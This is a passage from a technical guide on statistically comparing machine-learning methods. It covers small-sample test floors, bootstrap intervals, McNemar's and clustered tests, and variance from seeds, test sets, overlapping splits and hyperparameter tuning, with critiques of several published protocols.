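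The *Mann–Whitney test* is the unpaired counterpart. It compares every run of B with every run of A and counts how often B scores higher. If both methods have the same distribution of scores, every way of dividing the 2n runs into two groups of n is equally likely. There are C(2n, n) such divisions, the number of ways to choose n items from 2n, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/C(2n, n). An unpaired permutation test, which compares the group averages under every division, has the same smallest possible p-value.

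| Trials | Smallest p, paired (sign-flip, signed-rank) | Smallest p, unpaired (permutation, Mann–Whitney) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.002 |
| 7 | 0.016 | 0.0006 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.00001 |

Correcting for multiple tests makes the smallest possible p-value matter more. For 16 tests the Bonferroni threshold is 0.003, which the paired tests cannot reach with fewer than ten trials.

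Extra baseline runs lower the smallest p-value an unpaired test can give. With three runs of a compute-heavy new method and five of a lighter baseline, there are 56 ways to divide the runs, and the smallest two-sided Mann–Whitney p-value is 0.036. Permutation tests also have their clearest advantage over the t-test when group sizes are unequal. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) describes a dispute over whether a telephone company repaired its competitors' lines more slowly than its own. The data were 1,664 repair times for one group and 23 for the other, both with long upper tails. The one-sided p-value was 0.0045 from the pooled t-test, 0.030 from Welch's test and 0.017 from the permutation test. At the regulator's 1% threshold, only the pooled t-test would have counted against the company.

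### Rank tests in simulation

*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) compares six unpaired tests on simulated scores with normal, two-peaked and long-tailed distributions. With normal scores and a true gap of one standard deviation, the Mann–Whitney test detected the gap 0%, 21% and 51% of the time with three, five and ten runs per method, against 16%, 28% and 56% for the t-test. When both methods' scores had the same long tail, the Mann–Whitney test still detected the gap less often than the t-test at five runs (38% against 43%) but more often at ten (77% against 66%). Rank tests can therefore be better at detecting gaps between skewed scores, but only with roughly ten or more runs per method.

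The Mann–Whitney test is unreliable when the two methods' scores differ in shape or spread. When both methods had two-peaked scores but one varied twice as much as the other, the false-positive rate was above 10% at every sample size. When one method's scores were long-tailed and the other's were symmetric with the same median, the rate rose as runs were added. The test checks whether B beats A in half of all pairings, which equal medians do not guarantee when the shapes differ. A new method that usually trains well but sometimes fails produces this kind of difference in shape.

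Colas and colleagues also advise against permutation tests with fewer than ten runs because theirs gave too many false positives, but an exact test cannot do that. With three runs, their test detected a one-standard-deviation gap 25% of the time. An exact test would never have detected it, because its p-value cannot fall below 0.10. Their test probably ignored divisions of the runs that tie with the observed one, so it rejected whenever every run of one method beat every run of the other. With three runs each, that happens 10% of the time when the methods are equally good.

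### Why bootstrap intervals are too narrow

The bootstrap treats the observed differences as the whole population. It draws n of them with replacement, averages the draw, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the averages as the *percentile interval*.

With three differences, the bootstrap has 27 equally likely resamples. One of them repeats the smallest difference three times, and its probability of 3.7% exceeds the 2.5% that a 95% percentile interval cuts off at the bottom. The same is true at the top, so the interval runs from the smallest difference to the largest. It excludes zero whenever all three differences have the same sign, which happens 25% of the time if the methods are equally good and the differences are symmetric.

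For larger samples, Hesterberg gives two reasons why the bootstrap percentile interval is too narrow. The bootstrap in effect divides the squared deviations by n instead of n − 1, which makes the standard error too small by a factor of √((n − 1)/n), or 0.89 at n = 5. The interval also behaves as if its multiplier were 1.96, while the t-interval uses 2.78 for five values. With five values, the percentile interval is therefore about 63% as wide as the t-interval and misses the true mean about 15% of the time instead of 5%. With 20 values, it still misses about 7% of the time.

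Corrections to the bootstrap need more data than three runs provide. Hesterberg's expanded interval uses more extreme percentiles but is still poor at n = 5. The bootstrap-t interval, which resamples the t statistic, does well on small normal samples, but with three values, one resample in nine repeats a single value and has a standard deviation of zero. In 2018, Colas and colleagues advised against using the bootstrap test with fewer than 20 runs, and they raised the minimum to 50 based on their 2019 simulations.

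### A rule that cannot say yes

Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, combines a bootstrap interval and a sign-flip test into a protocol for small gains. The interval is *BCa*, meaning a percentile interval adjusted for bias and skewness. A researcher trains both methods on the same few seeds and may claim an improvement only if the entire interval is above zero and the sign-flip p-value is below 0.05.

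Du tried the protocol with three seeds on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-10N (the same images with error-prone human labels) and AG News (news headlines in four categories). The smaller of the two changes tested was label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less than fully confident. The larger one added stronger image augmentation or, for text, random word deletion. Du also compared each of two baselines with an identical copy.

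| Data | Change | Mean gain (points) | BCa 95% interval | Sign-flip p | Unpaired Welch p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | Smaller | 1.82 | 0.37 to 2.62 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | Larger | 0.93 | 0.32 to 1.47 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10N | Smaller | 1.02 | −1.26 to 2.25 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| CIFAR-10N | Larger | 0.93 | 0.35 to 1.41 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
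| AG News | None | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AG News | Smaller | 0.64 | 0.46 to 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| AG News | Larger | 1.03 | 0.76 to 1.20 | 0.24 | 0.003 |

None of the gains passed the protocol, and Du presents this as a guardrail against overly optimistic results from the unpaired test. But with three seeds, the sign-flip p-value can only be 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 or 1.00. The entries of 0.24 are 0.25, estimated from randomly drawn signs. A gain of 50 points would have failed just as a gain of half a point would, so the failures carry no information about these gains.

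The table also does not show that the t-test was too optimistic. Du chose the changes to produce real gains, and expected 0.5 to 1 point on AG News from the smaller one and about 1 point from the larger. The measured gains were 0.64 and 1.03. The p-value of 0.003 remains significant after Holm's correction for the six comparisons, although 0.03 does not. If the ends of the two AG News intervals are the smallest and largest of the three differences, a paired t-test would give p of about 0.02 for each. The larger change probably does help on AG News.

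The rows without a change were meant to measure false positives, but Du used the same code and seed for both runs in each pair. This made the two runs identical, so every difference was exactly zero and no test could produce a false positive. The unpaired test's p of 1.00 requires equal averages, so it must have compared the same identical runs. A valid check would give the two copies of the baseline different seeds and repeat the comparison hundreds of times, for instance by resampling from a large pool of runs. Estimating a 5% false-positive rate to within two points takes about 460 comparisons.

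With five seeds, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0625, so the rule still cannot reach significance, although Du states that five or more seeds give the protocol reasonable power to detect moderate effects. With six seeds, the rule can reach significance only if all six differences are positive. When the true gain equals one standard deviation of the differences, that happens 35% of the time, while a paired t-test would detect the gain about half the time.

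### Printing the floor beside the interval

Shoeb and colleagues propose a method that skips weight updates for training examples the network has already learned. For each comparison over three seeds, they report the mean difference, a t-interval with two degrees of freedom, and the p-value of a *sign test*, which depends only on how many differences are positive. They state that the sign test cannot give a p-value below 0.25 with three seeds, and they call none of their results significant.

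In their main experiment, the new method skipped 4.61 percentage points more of the updates than the earlier method it builds on, with a 95% t-interval of 4.00 to 5.22. The three differences were 4.89, 4.44 and 4.51, and few readers would doubt the advantage. The sign test gives a p-value of 0.25 and a paired t-test about 0.001. The p-values differ only because the t-test assumes that the differences are normal. The t-interval relies on the same assumption, so if they accept it for the interval, they could have called the result significant.

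The floor applies separately to each of the eight settings. In all eight, the new method's average accuracy was below that of full training, by 0.08 to 0.87 points. If skipping updates had no effect on accuracy in any setting, the probability of all eight average differences having the same sign would be 2/2⁸, or 0.008. Anyone who runs this test now is choosing it after seeing the results, but a researcher could plan it in advance, and it uses the 24 pairs far more effectively than eight separate tests do.

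### The probability of outperforming

Bouthillier and colleagues propose instead to estimate the probability that A beats B in a single trial. Their estimate is the share of paired trials that A wins, with a percentile-bootstrap interval around it. They recommend calling A better if the interval's lower end is above 0.5 and its upper end is above 0.75. The first condition rules out chance, and the second is meant to rule out trivial gains.

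They simulated decisions with 50 runs per method. Comparing single runs gave about 10% false positives and missed about 75% of real improvements. Requiring the averages to differ by a typical published gain, about two standard deviations, kept false positives below 5% but missed about 90%. Their own criterion had about 5% false positives and missed about 30%. The simulation did not include a t-test, which they acknowledge would adapt its threshold to the variance and the number of runs. With 50 runs per method, an unpaired t-test would almost never miss a method whose true probability of winning is 0.75.

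The gap needed to reach that threshold also depends on the design. For normally distributed scores and independent runs, a probability of 0.75 corresponds to a gap of 0.95 run standard deviations. If paired runs share a class permutation and their scores correlate at 0.8, a gap of 0.43 standard deviations is enough. The criterion also ignores the size of wins and losses. If B gains half a point in nine runs out of ten and loses 20 points in the tenth, it wins 90% of the time but is 1.55 points worse on average.

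The recommended minimum of 29 runs comes from a formula for the Mann–Whitney test, which compares every run of A with every run of B, but the estimate uses only the 29 matched pairs. A must win at least 20 of them to pass. If its true probability of beating B is 0.75, it passes 83% of the time, not the intended 95%. With 29 pairs, requiring the interval's upper end to exceed 0.75 has no effect, because every interval whose lower end is above 0.5 already meets that requirement. The rule is unreliable with three trials, because three wins out of three give an interval from 1 to 1, which passes, and equally good methods produce that result one time in eight.

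### Bayesian comparison

Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016), in *Time for a Change*, want machine learning to abandon significance tests. They argue that researchers want to know the probability that one method is better than another, and a p-value gives neither that probability nor the size of the gain. When they compared two classifiers on a hepatitis dataset, they got p = 0.077 from 15 test results and p = 0.048 from all 100, although the accuracies differed by less than a point.

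A Bayesian analysis starts from a *prior*, a distribution describing what the researcher believes about the gap before the experiment, and updates it with the data to a *posterior*. Williams, who also recommends this approach, gives the posterior for paired differences under a prior that favours no value. It is a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, centred on the mean difference m, with scale s/√n. The researcher also sets an equivalence margin, here called a *region of practical equivalence*, and reports how much of the posterior lies below, inside and above it.

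In the invented example with five shared seeds, B's mean gain was 0.5 with a standard error of 0.195. The posterior probability that B is better is 0.969. The probability that the two methods are within one point of each other is 0.968, and the probability that B is better by more than a point is 0.031. These probabilities match the p-values from the ordinary tests. Half the paired p-value of 0.062 is 0.031, the probability that B is not better. The equivalence test's p-values, 0.0008 and 0.031, are the probabilities that B is worse by more than a point and better by more than a point. The Bayesian version gives the probabilities that researchers ask about, but with this prior its interval from three trials is exactly as wide as the t-interval.

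Without a region of equivalence, a researcher who declares a winner whenever the posterior probability that either method is better passes 0.95 will do so in 10% of comparisons between equally good methods. Williams mentions a default region of ±0.1 standard deviations of the differences. That may suit comparisons over thousands of test examples, but placing 95% of the posterior inside it would take about 390 trials, even if the observed gap were zero.

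Trials that use random splits of one dataset need a further correction because their training sets overlap, so the differences are not independent. Benavoli and colleagues use Nadeau and Bengio's approximation, which replaces 1/n in the squared standard error with 1/n plus the ratio of test to training examples. With five random splits of 90% training and 10% test data, this widens the interval by about 25%.

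A Bayesian analysis adds information to the runs only through its prior. Suppose the run standard deviation is known from earlier experiments, and the researcher expects true gaps to be centred on zero with a spread of one such standard deviation. If three runs of each method then show a gap of two standard deviations in favour of method B, the posterior mean gap is 1.2 standard deviations and the probability that B is better is 97%. The prior has shrunk an estimate that was probably too large, which is useful with so few runs. But a more sceptical prior, with half that spread, gives a posterior mean of 0.55 and a probability of 90% from the same six runs.

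## What uncertainty do repeated training runs leave out?

Repeated runs show how much a score varies with whatever the researcher redraws for each run, usually the initial weights and the order of the training examples. The test examples, the training data and the tuned hyperparameters normally stay the same in every run, so a t-test across runs doesn't measure how much the result would have changed if any of these had been different.

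### Pairing over test examples

A researcher with only one trained model from each method can still compare the two on each test example. If each answer is simply right or wrong, only the examples on which the two models disagree help to show which is better. Suppose that, out of 10,000 test images, model A alone is right on 200 and model B alone is right on 260. If the models were equally accurate, a disagreement would be as likely to favour one as the other. McNemar's test checks this. Write a and b for the two counts. The statistic that Williams gives is

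(|a − b| − 1)² / (a + b),

which approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. Here it is 59²/460 = 7.6, so p = 0.006. If the two accuracies are 90.0% and 90.6%, an unpaired comparison of the same results gives p = 0.15, because it ignores how often the two models are right or wrong on the same images.

For graded scores, such as the probability a model gives to the right answer, researchers usually use a paired t-test on the differences for each example. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this test for comparing language models that answer the same questions. In a worked example where two models' scores correlate at 0.5 across questions, Miller reports that pairing reduces the variance of the gap by a third. However, Miller's formula gives a reduction of a half, which matches the factor 1 − ρ for paired runs.

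Test questions often come in groups, such as several questions about one passage, so their scores are not independent. Miller's *clustered* standard error accounts for this. Its square is the ordinary squared standard error plus a term for the groups. To compute that term, multiply the two scores' deviations from the mean for every ordered pair of different questions in the same group, add up the products, and divide by n², where n is the number of questions. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test, the standard error for an Anthropic model rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. This threefold increase means that the questions give about as much information as one ninth as many independent questions. On MGSM, which contains the same arithmetic problems in many languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

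Williams handles the same problem by averaging. One worked example has 20,343 test cases, each a second of mouse video. They come from only 176 combinations of mouse and clip, so Williams averages within each combination and tests the 176 averages.

Language models also add noise because they can answer the same question differently each time. Miller shows that asking each question K times divides only this part of the variance by K. If question difficulty is spread evenly between 0 and 1, asking twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. These repeats all use one trained model, so they don't measure how the answers would change if the model were retrained.

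### One trained model from each method

All these tests compare trained models. In *Reproducibility of Training Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Analysis*, Bosma, Peeters and colleagues (2023) measured what happens when researchers use such tests to compare training methods. They retrained three published cancer-detection algorithms on fixed training data, two of them seven times and the third ten times. Each run produced an ensemble of 5 or 20 networks. They then compared runs of the same algorithm with a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test patients and recalculates the difference in performance between the two ensembles.

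Every comparison was between a method and itself, so about 5% should have given p below 0.05. But 26 of 174 (15%) did, and 12 (6.9%) gave p below 0.01. These comparisons come from only 24 ensembles, and each pair counts twice, once in each direction. Bosma and colleagues' 95% interval for the 15% rate, 10% to 20%, is too narrow because it treats all 174 as independent. But when they compared the individual networks in the ensembles, they found a similar rate, 16% of 22,180 comparisons.

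Both rates for the ensembles could be explained by the gap between two retrained ensembles varying about 1.6 times as widely as the bootstrap estimates. A one-sided test would then give p below 0.05 about 15% of the time and below 0.01 about 7% of the time. The test sets had 300 to 602 patients. A larger test set would raise both rates, because it shrinks the bootstrap's standard error but leaves the variation between runs unchanged.

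Bosma and colleagues also simulated a public contest in prostate-cancer detection, assuming that every team's method varied between training runs as much as their own did. In the simulation, the winning entry came first again only 38% of the time when all the teams retrained.

The proposed remedy is a permutation test on the scores of whole runs. In 30,000 simulated comparisons with ten runs per method, the test gave p below 0.05 in 4.7% of them. However, it takes far more compute. One prostate or pancreas ensemble took about 180 hours on a GPU, so ten runs of each of two methods would take about 3,600 hours.

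According to Williams, Dietterich recommended McNemar's test for algorithms that a researcher can run only once. For neural networks that vary a lot between runs, a significant result from this test is good evidence that the two trained networks differ, but weak evidence that the methods do.

### Averaging over seeds before pairing over queries

A common compromise is to train each model several times but still test over examples. In *InPars-Light*, Boytsov, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained each of their search-ranking models with three seeds, averaged each query's score over the three runs, and compared models with a paired t-test on these averages. Because the sample is the set of queries, the test assesses whether the gap between the trained networks would hold for new queries, not whether it would hold after retraining with new seeds.

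In one of their own experiments, they pretrained DeBERTa, a language model with 435 million parameters, on synthetic queries from all their collections together. On a collection of about 3,400 Google queries, the average score fell from 0.462 to 0.327, and the drop was significant in their test. But one of the three new runs had failed to converge. The best run scored 0.475 with this pretraining and 0.492 without it. If the other successful run also scored about 0.475, the failed run scored about 0.03, and a Welch test on the three runs per method would give a t of only about 0.9. With thousands of queries, the test can establish that these three networks did worse on average, but there are only three runs from which to estimate how often training fails.

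Boytsov and colleagues noticed the failure and also reported the best runs, concluding that the change neither helped nor substantially harmed this model. Comparing best runs has the opposite fault, because a method that fails in one run out of three is worse than its best run suggests.

Adding seeds does not fix confidence intervals that resample only the test examples. In Knopov and Shvai's simulations, when the standard deviation between runs was 0.01 in AUROC, 95% intervals of this kind contained the true gap only about 53% of the time, whether each method had two runs or twelve. More runs bring the average gap closer to the true gap, but they narrow the interval just as fast.

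### Many runs on one test set

A t-test across runs has the opposite blind spot. If all the runs use one test set, the result applies to that test set. Knopov and Shvai split the gap that a very large number of runs would show on test set T into three parts:

gap on T = Δ + d_A(T) − d_B(T).

Δ is the gap between the methods over all possible test examples, and each d is the extra advantage that one method happens to gain from the examples in T. A test set that is easy for both methods raises both scores equally, so the gap does not change. But if T happens to contain many images that suit B, adding more runs does not remove that advantage from the gap, and it does not show in the scatter between runs.

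The scatter between runs can be much smaller than the uncertainty from the test set. On the SST-2 film reviews, Knopov and Shvai found that the accuracies of the 25 MultiBERTs networks had a standard deviation of 0.49 points. With 872 test sentences and an accuracy of 92%, the binomial formula gives a standard deviation of 0.92 points across fresh test sets. The scatter between networks is smaller because they largely get the same sentences right. All 25 were right on 82% of the test sentences.

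Knopov and Shvai advise planning such an experiment from the run-to-run spread alone and limiting the claim to that benchmark. Testing for equivalence within one point on SST-2 then takes about five runs per method. Including the binomial variance would raise this to 20, but extra runs cannot reduce the uncertainty from a shared test set.

Resampling the examples can estimate how the gap between methods would vary over new examples from the same source. It cannot show whether the benchmark resembles the intended use, so a researcher needs several benchmarks to assess that.

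### Counting runs and examples together

Runs and test examples form a crossed design, like every seed on every class permutation. With R independent runs of each method and N shared test examples, the variance of the average gap is

2σ²/R + ω²/N + 2ε²/(R × N).

Here σ² is the variance between runs that affects all examples alike, ω² is the variance of the true gap across examples, and ε² is the remaining noise in one run on one example. A test across runs leaves out ω², and a test across examples leaves out σ².

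This invented case has 1,000 test examples, and the three variances are 0.16, 225 and 300 squared percentage points. The last two are large because each example scores either 0 or 100.

| Runs per method | True standard error (points) | From a test across runs | From a test across examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | none | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.50 |

With twenty runs, the test across examples gives nearly the true standard error, while the test across runs gives less than half of it. With a larger test set and few runs, the test across runs would be more accurate.

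In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) developed a bootstrap that covers both sources of uncertainty. It draws pretrained networks and test examples separately, each with replacement, and calculates the gap between the methods on the resulting grid. The p-value is the share of many such draws in which the gap has the wrong sign. If both methods start from the same pretrained networks, each draw uses the same networks for both, which makes the analysis paired. Otherwise, the networks are drawn separately for each method, but the test examples are still the same for both.

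They applied it to gender bias in systems that work out which person a pronoun refers to. The bias score measures how closely the system's associations between 60 occupations and gender follow US employment statistics. Further pretraining on text with randomly swapped pronouns lowered the average score from 0.42 to 0.26 (paired, p = 0.001). They also pretrained 25 new networks on such text from the start, and the average score was 0.19. The p-value for the improvement from 0.26 to 0.19 depends on what the bootstrap resamples.

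| What the bootstrap resamples | p-value |
|---|---|
| Networks only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

A researcher who treated the 60 occupations as the whole population would have found a clearly significant improvement. However, the joint p-value may be somewhat too high. If the resampled gaps are roughly normal, the first two p-values imply standard errors of about 0.027 and 0.041, which combine to 0.049, but the third implies 0.057. This can happen because, as Knopov and Shvai explain, resampling two crossed factors counts the remaining noise more than once, up to about three times.

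With few runs, the two-level interval can instead be too narrow. Knopov and Shvai found that with two runs per method, the 95% interval covered the true gap only 73% to 84% of the time when variation between runs dominated. In their main simulation, coverage rose to about 94% with five to eight runs. For three runs or fewer, they recommend a Welch interval on the run scores, which limits the claim to the test set used.

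### Training sets that overlap

A researcher can include variation from the data by splitting the dataset several times and training both methods on every split. The results are paired, but the splits are not independent. In ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and holds out each part in turn, any two training sets share eight ninths of their examples.

Suppose the differences from J splits each have variance V and correlate with one another at ρ. The variance of their average is

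V × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/J],

which never falls below ρV. Their sample variance s² estimates only (1 − ρ)V, because whatever all the splits share does not show in the scatter. The ordinary paired t-test uses s²/J and is therefore too small on both counts. Dividing one expression by the other shows that the right value is

s² × [1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ)].

The correlation ρ cannot be estimated from one set of splits. Nadeau and Bengio's correction assumes that ρ equals the share of the data used for testing, so ρ/(1 − ρ) is the ratio of test to training examples. With 90% of the data used for training, that ratio is 1/9 and ρ is 0.1, so averaging over any number of splits is no more precise than averaging over ten independent ones. If this assumption holds, the ordinary test gives false positives about 15% of the time with ten random splits and about 57% with a hundred.

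Dietterich's *5×2 cross-validation test* limits the overlap instead. The researcher randomly divides the data into two halves, trains both methods on each half and tests them on the other, and does this five times. The two training sets in each division share no examples. The table gives invented results for B's gain over A in percentage points.

| Division | First half held out | Second half held out | Squared deviations from their mean, summed |
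|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.08 |

Dietterich's statistic divides the first difference by the square root of the average of the last column:

t = 1.2 / √(1.22/5) = 2.43,

with five degrees of freedom. The choice of the first difference is arbitrary, and if the two results of division 1 had come in the other order, t would have been 0.81. Williams notes that Alpaydın later combined the possible statistics into a single F test. It divides the sum of all ten squared differences by twice the sum of the last column.

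| Test on the same ten differences | Statistic | Degrees of freedom | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paired t-test | 6.71 | 9 | 0.0001 |
| Dietterich's 5×2 t-test | 2.43 | 5 | 0.059 |
| Alpaydın's combined F test | 3.98 | 10 and 5 | 0.07 |
| t-test with Nadeau and Bengio's correction | 2.02 | 9 | 0.074 |

The average gain is 0.9 points in every case. The ordinary test makes this gain look almost certain, but it falls just short of significance in the other three tests. The correction is only approximate here because Nadeau and Bengio worked with random splits, not repeated halves. The 5×2 design also has a drawback for deep learning because every network trains on half the data, and a different method may be better with the full dataset.

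Bouthillier and colleagues apply no such correction to their random splits. They aim to estimate a method's average score over all possible splits of a single dataset. Random splits are independent draws for that purpose, but the conclusion applies only to that dataset, not to new data from the same source.

### Tuning done once

Most researchers tune each method's hyperparameters once and then train it several times with the chosen settings. A lucky search benefits every one of those runs. Bouthillier and colleagues derive the variance of the average of k such runs:

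V/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρV,

where V is the variance of one run and ρ is the average correlation between runs that share a tuning outcome. This is the same formula as for overlapping splits, written differently. With ρ = 0.2, five runs leave 36% of V and a hundred leave 21%. The rest comes from the search, so even an unlimited number of runs is worth only five independently tuned ones.

They measured the effect on their five tasks by comparing up to 100 runs after a single hyperparameter search with runs that each had their own search. Changing only the initial weights, the most common practice, did best on a sentence-entailment task, where the average of 100 runs was still only as precise as the average of two independently tuned runs. When only the data split changed, the average was as precise as that of two to ten independently tuned runs, depending on the task. When everything except the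 tuning changed, it was as precise as that of two to 100. This last method took 21 hours for 100 runs, compared with 1,070 hours for 100 runs that each had their own search.

A comparison of two methods includes the luck of two separate tuning searches, and sharing seeds between the methods does not cancel it. Suppose the tuning outcome and the random seed contribute equal variance, which roughly matches the finding that tuning varied scores about as much as initial weights did. If two methods are equally good on average after tuning, and each gets one search and five runs, an unpaired t-test finds a significant difference about 37% of the time. With twenty runs each, it does so about two thirds of the time, because the extra runs make the test more sensitive to differences caused by the searches.

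The significant result is still correct about the two tuned configurations, but a claim about the methods requires repeating the search and treating each search as one replicate. In the same example, averaging one run from each of five searches would give a third of the variance of averaging five runs from one search. A researcher without enough compute for five full searches could split one search of 200 training runs into five searches of 40, though shorter searches may find worse settings and vary more.
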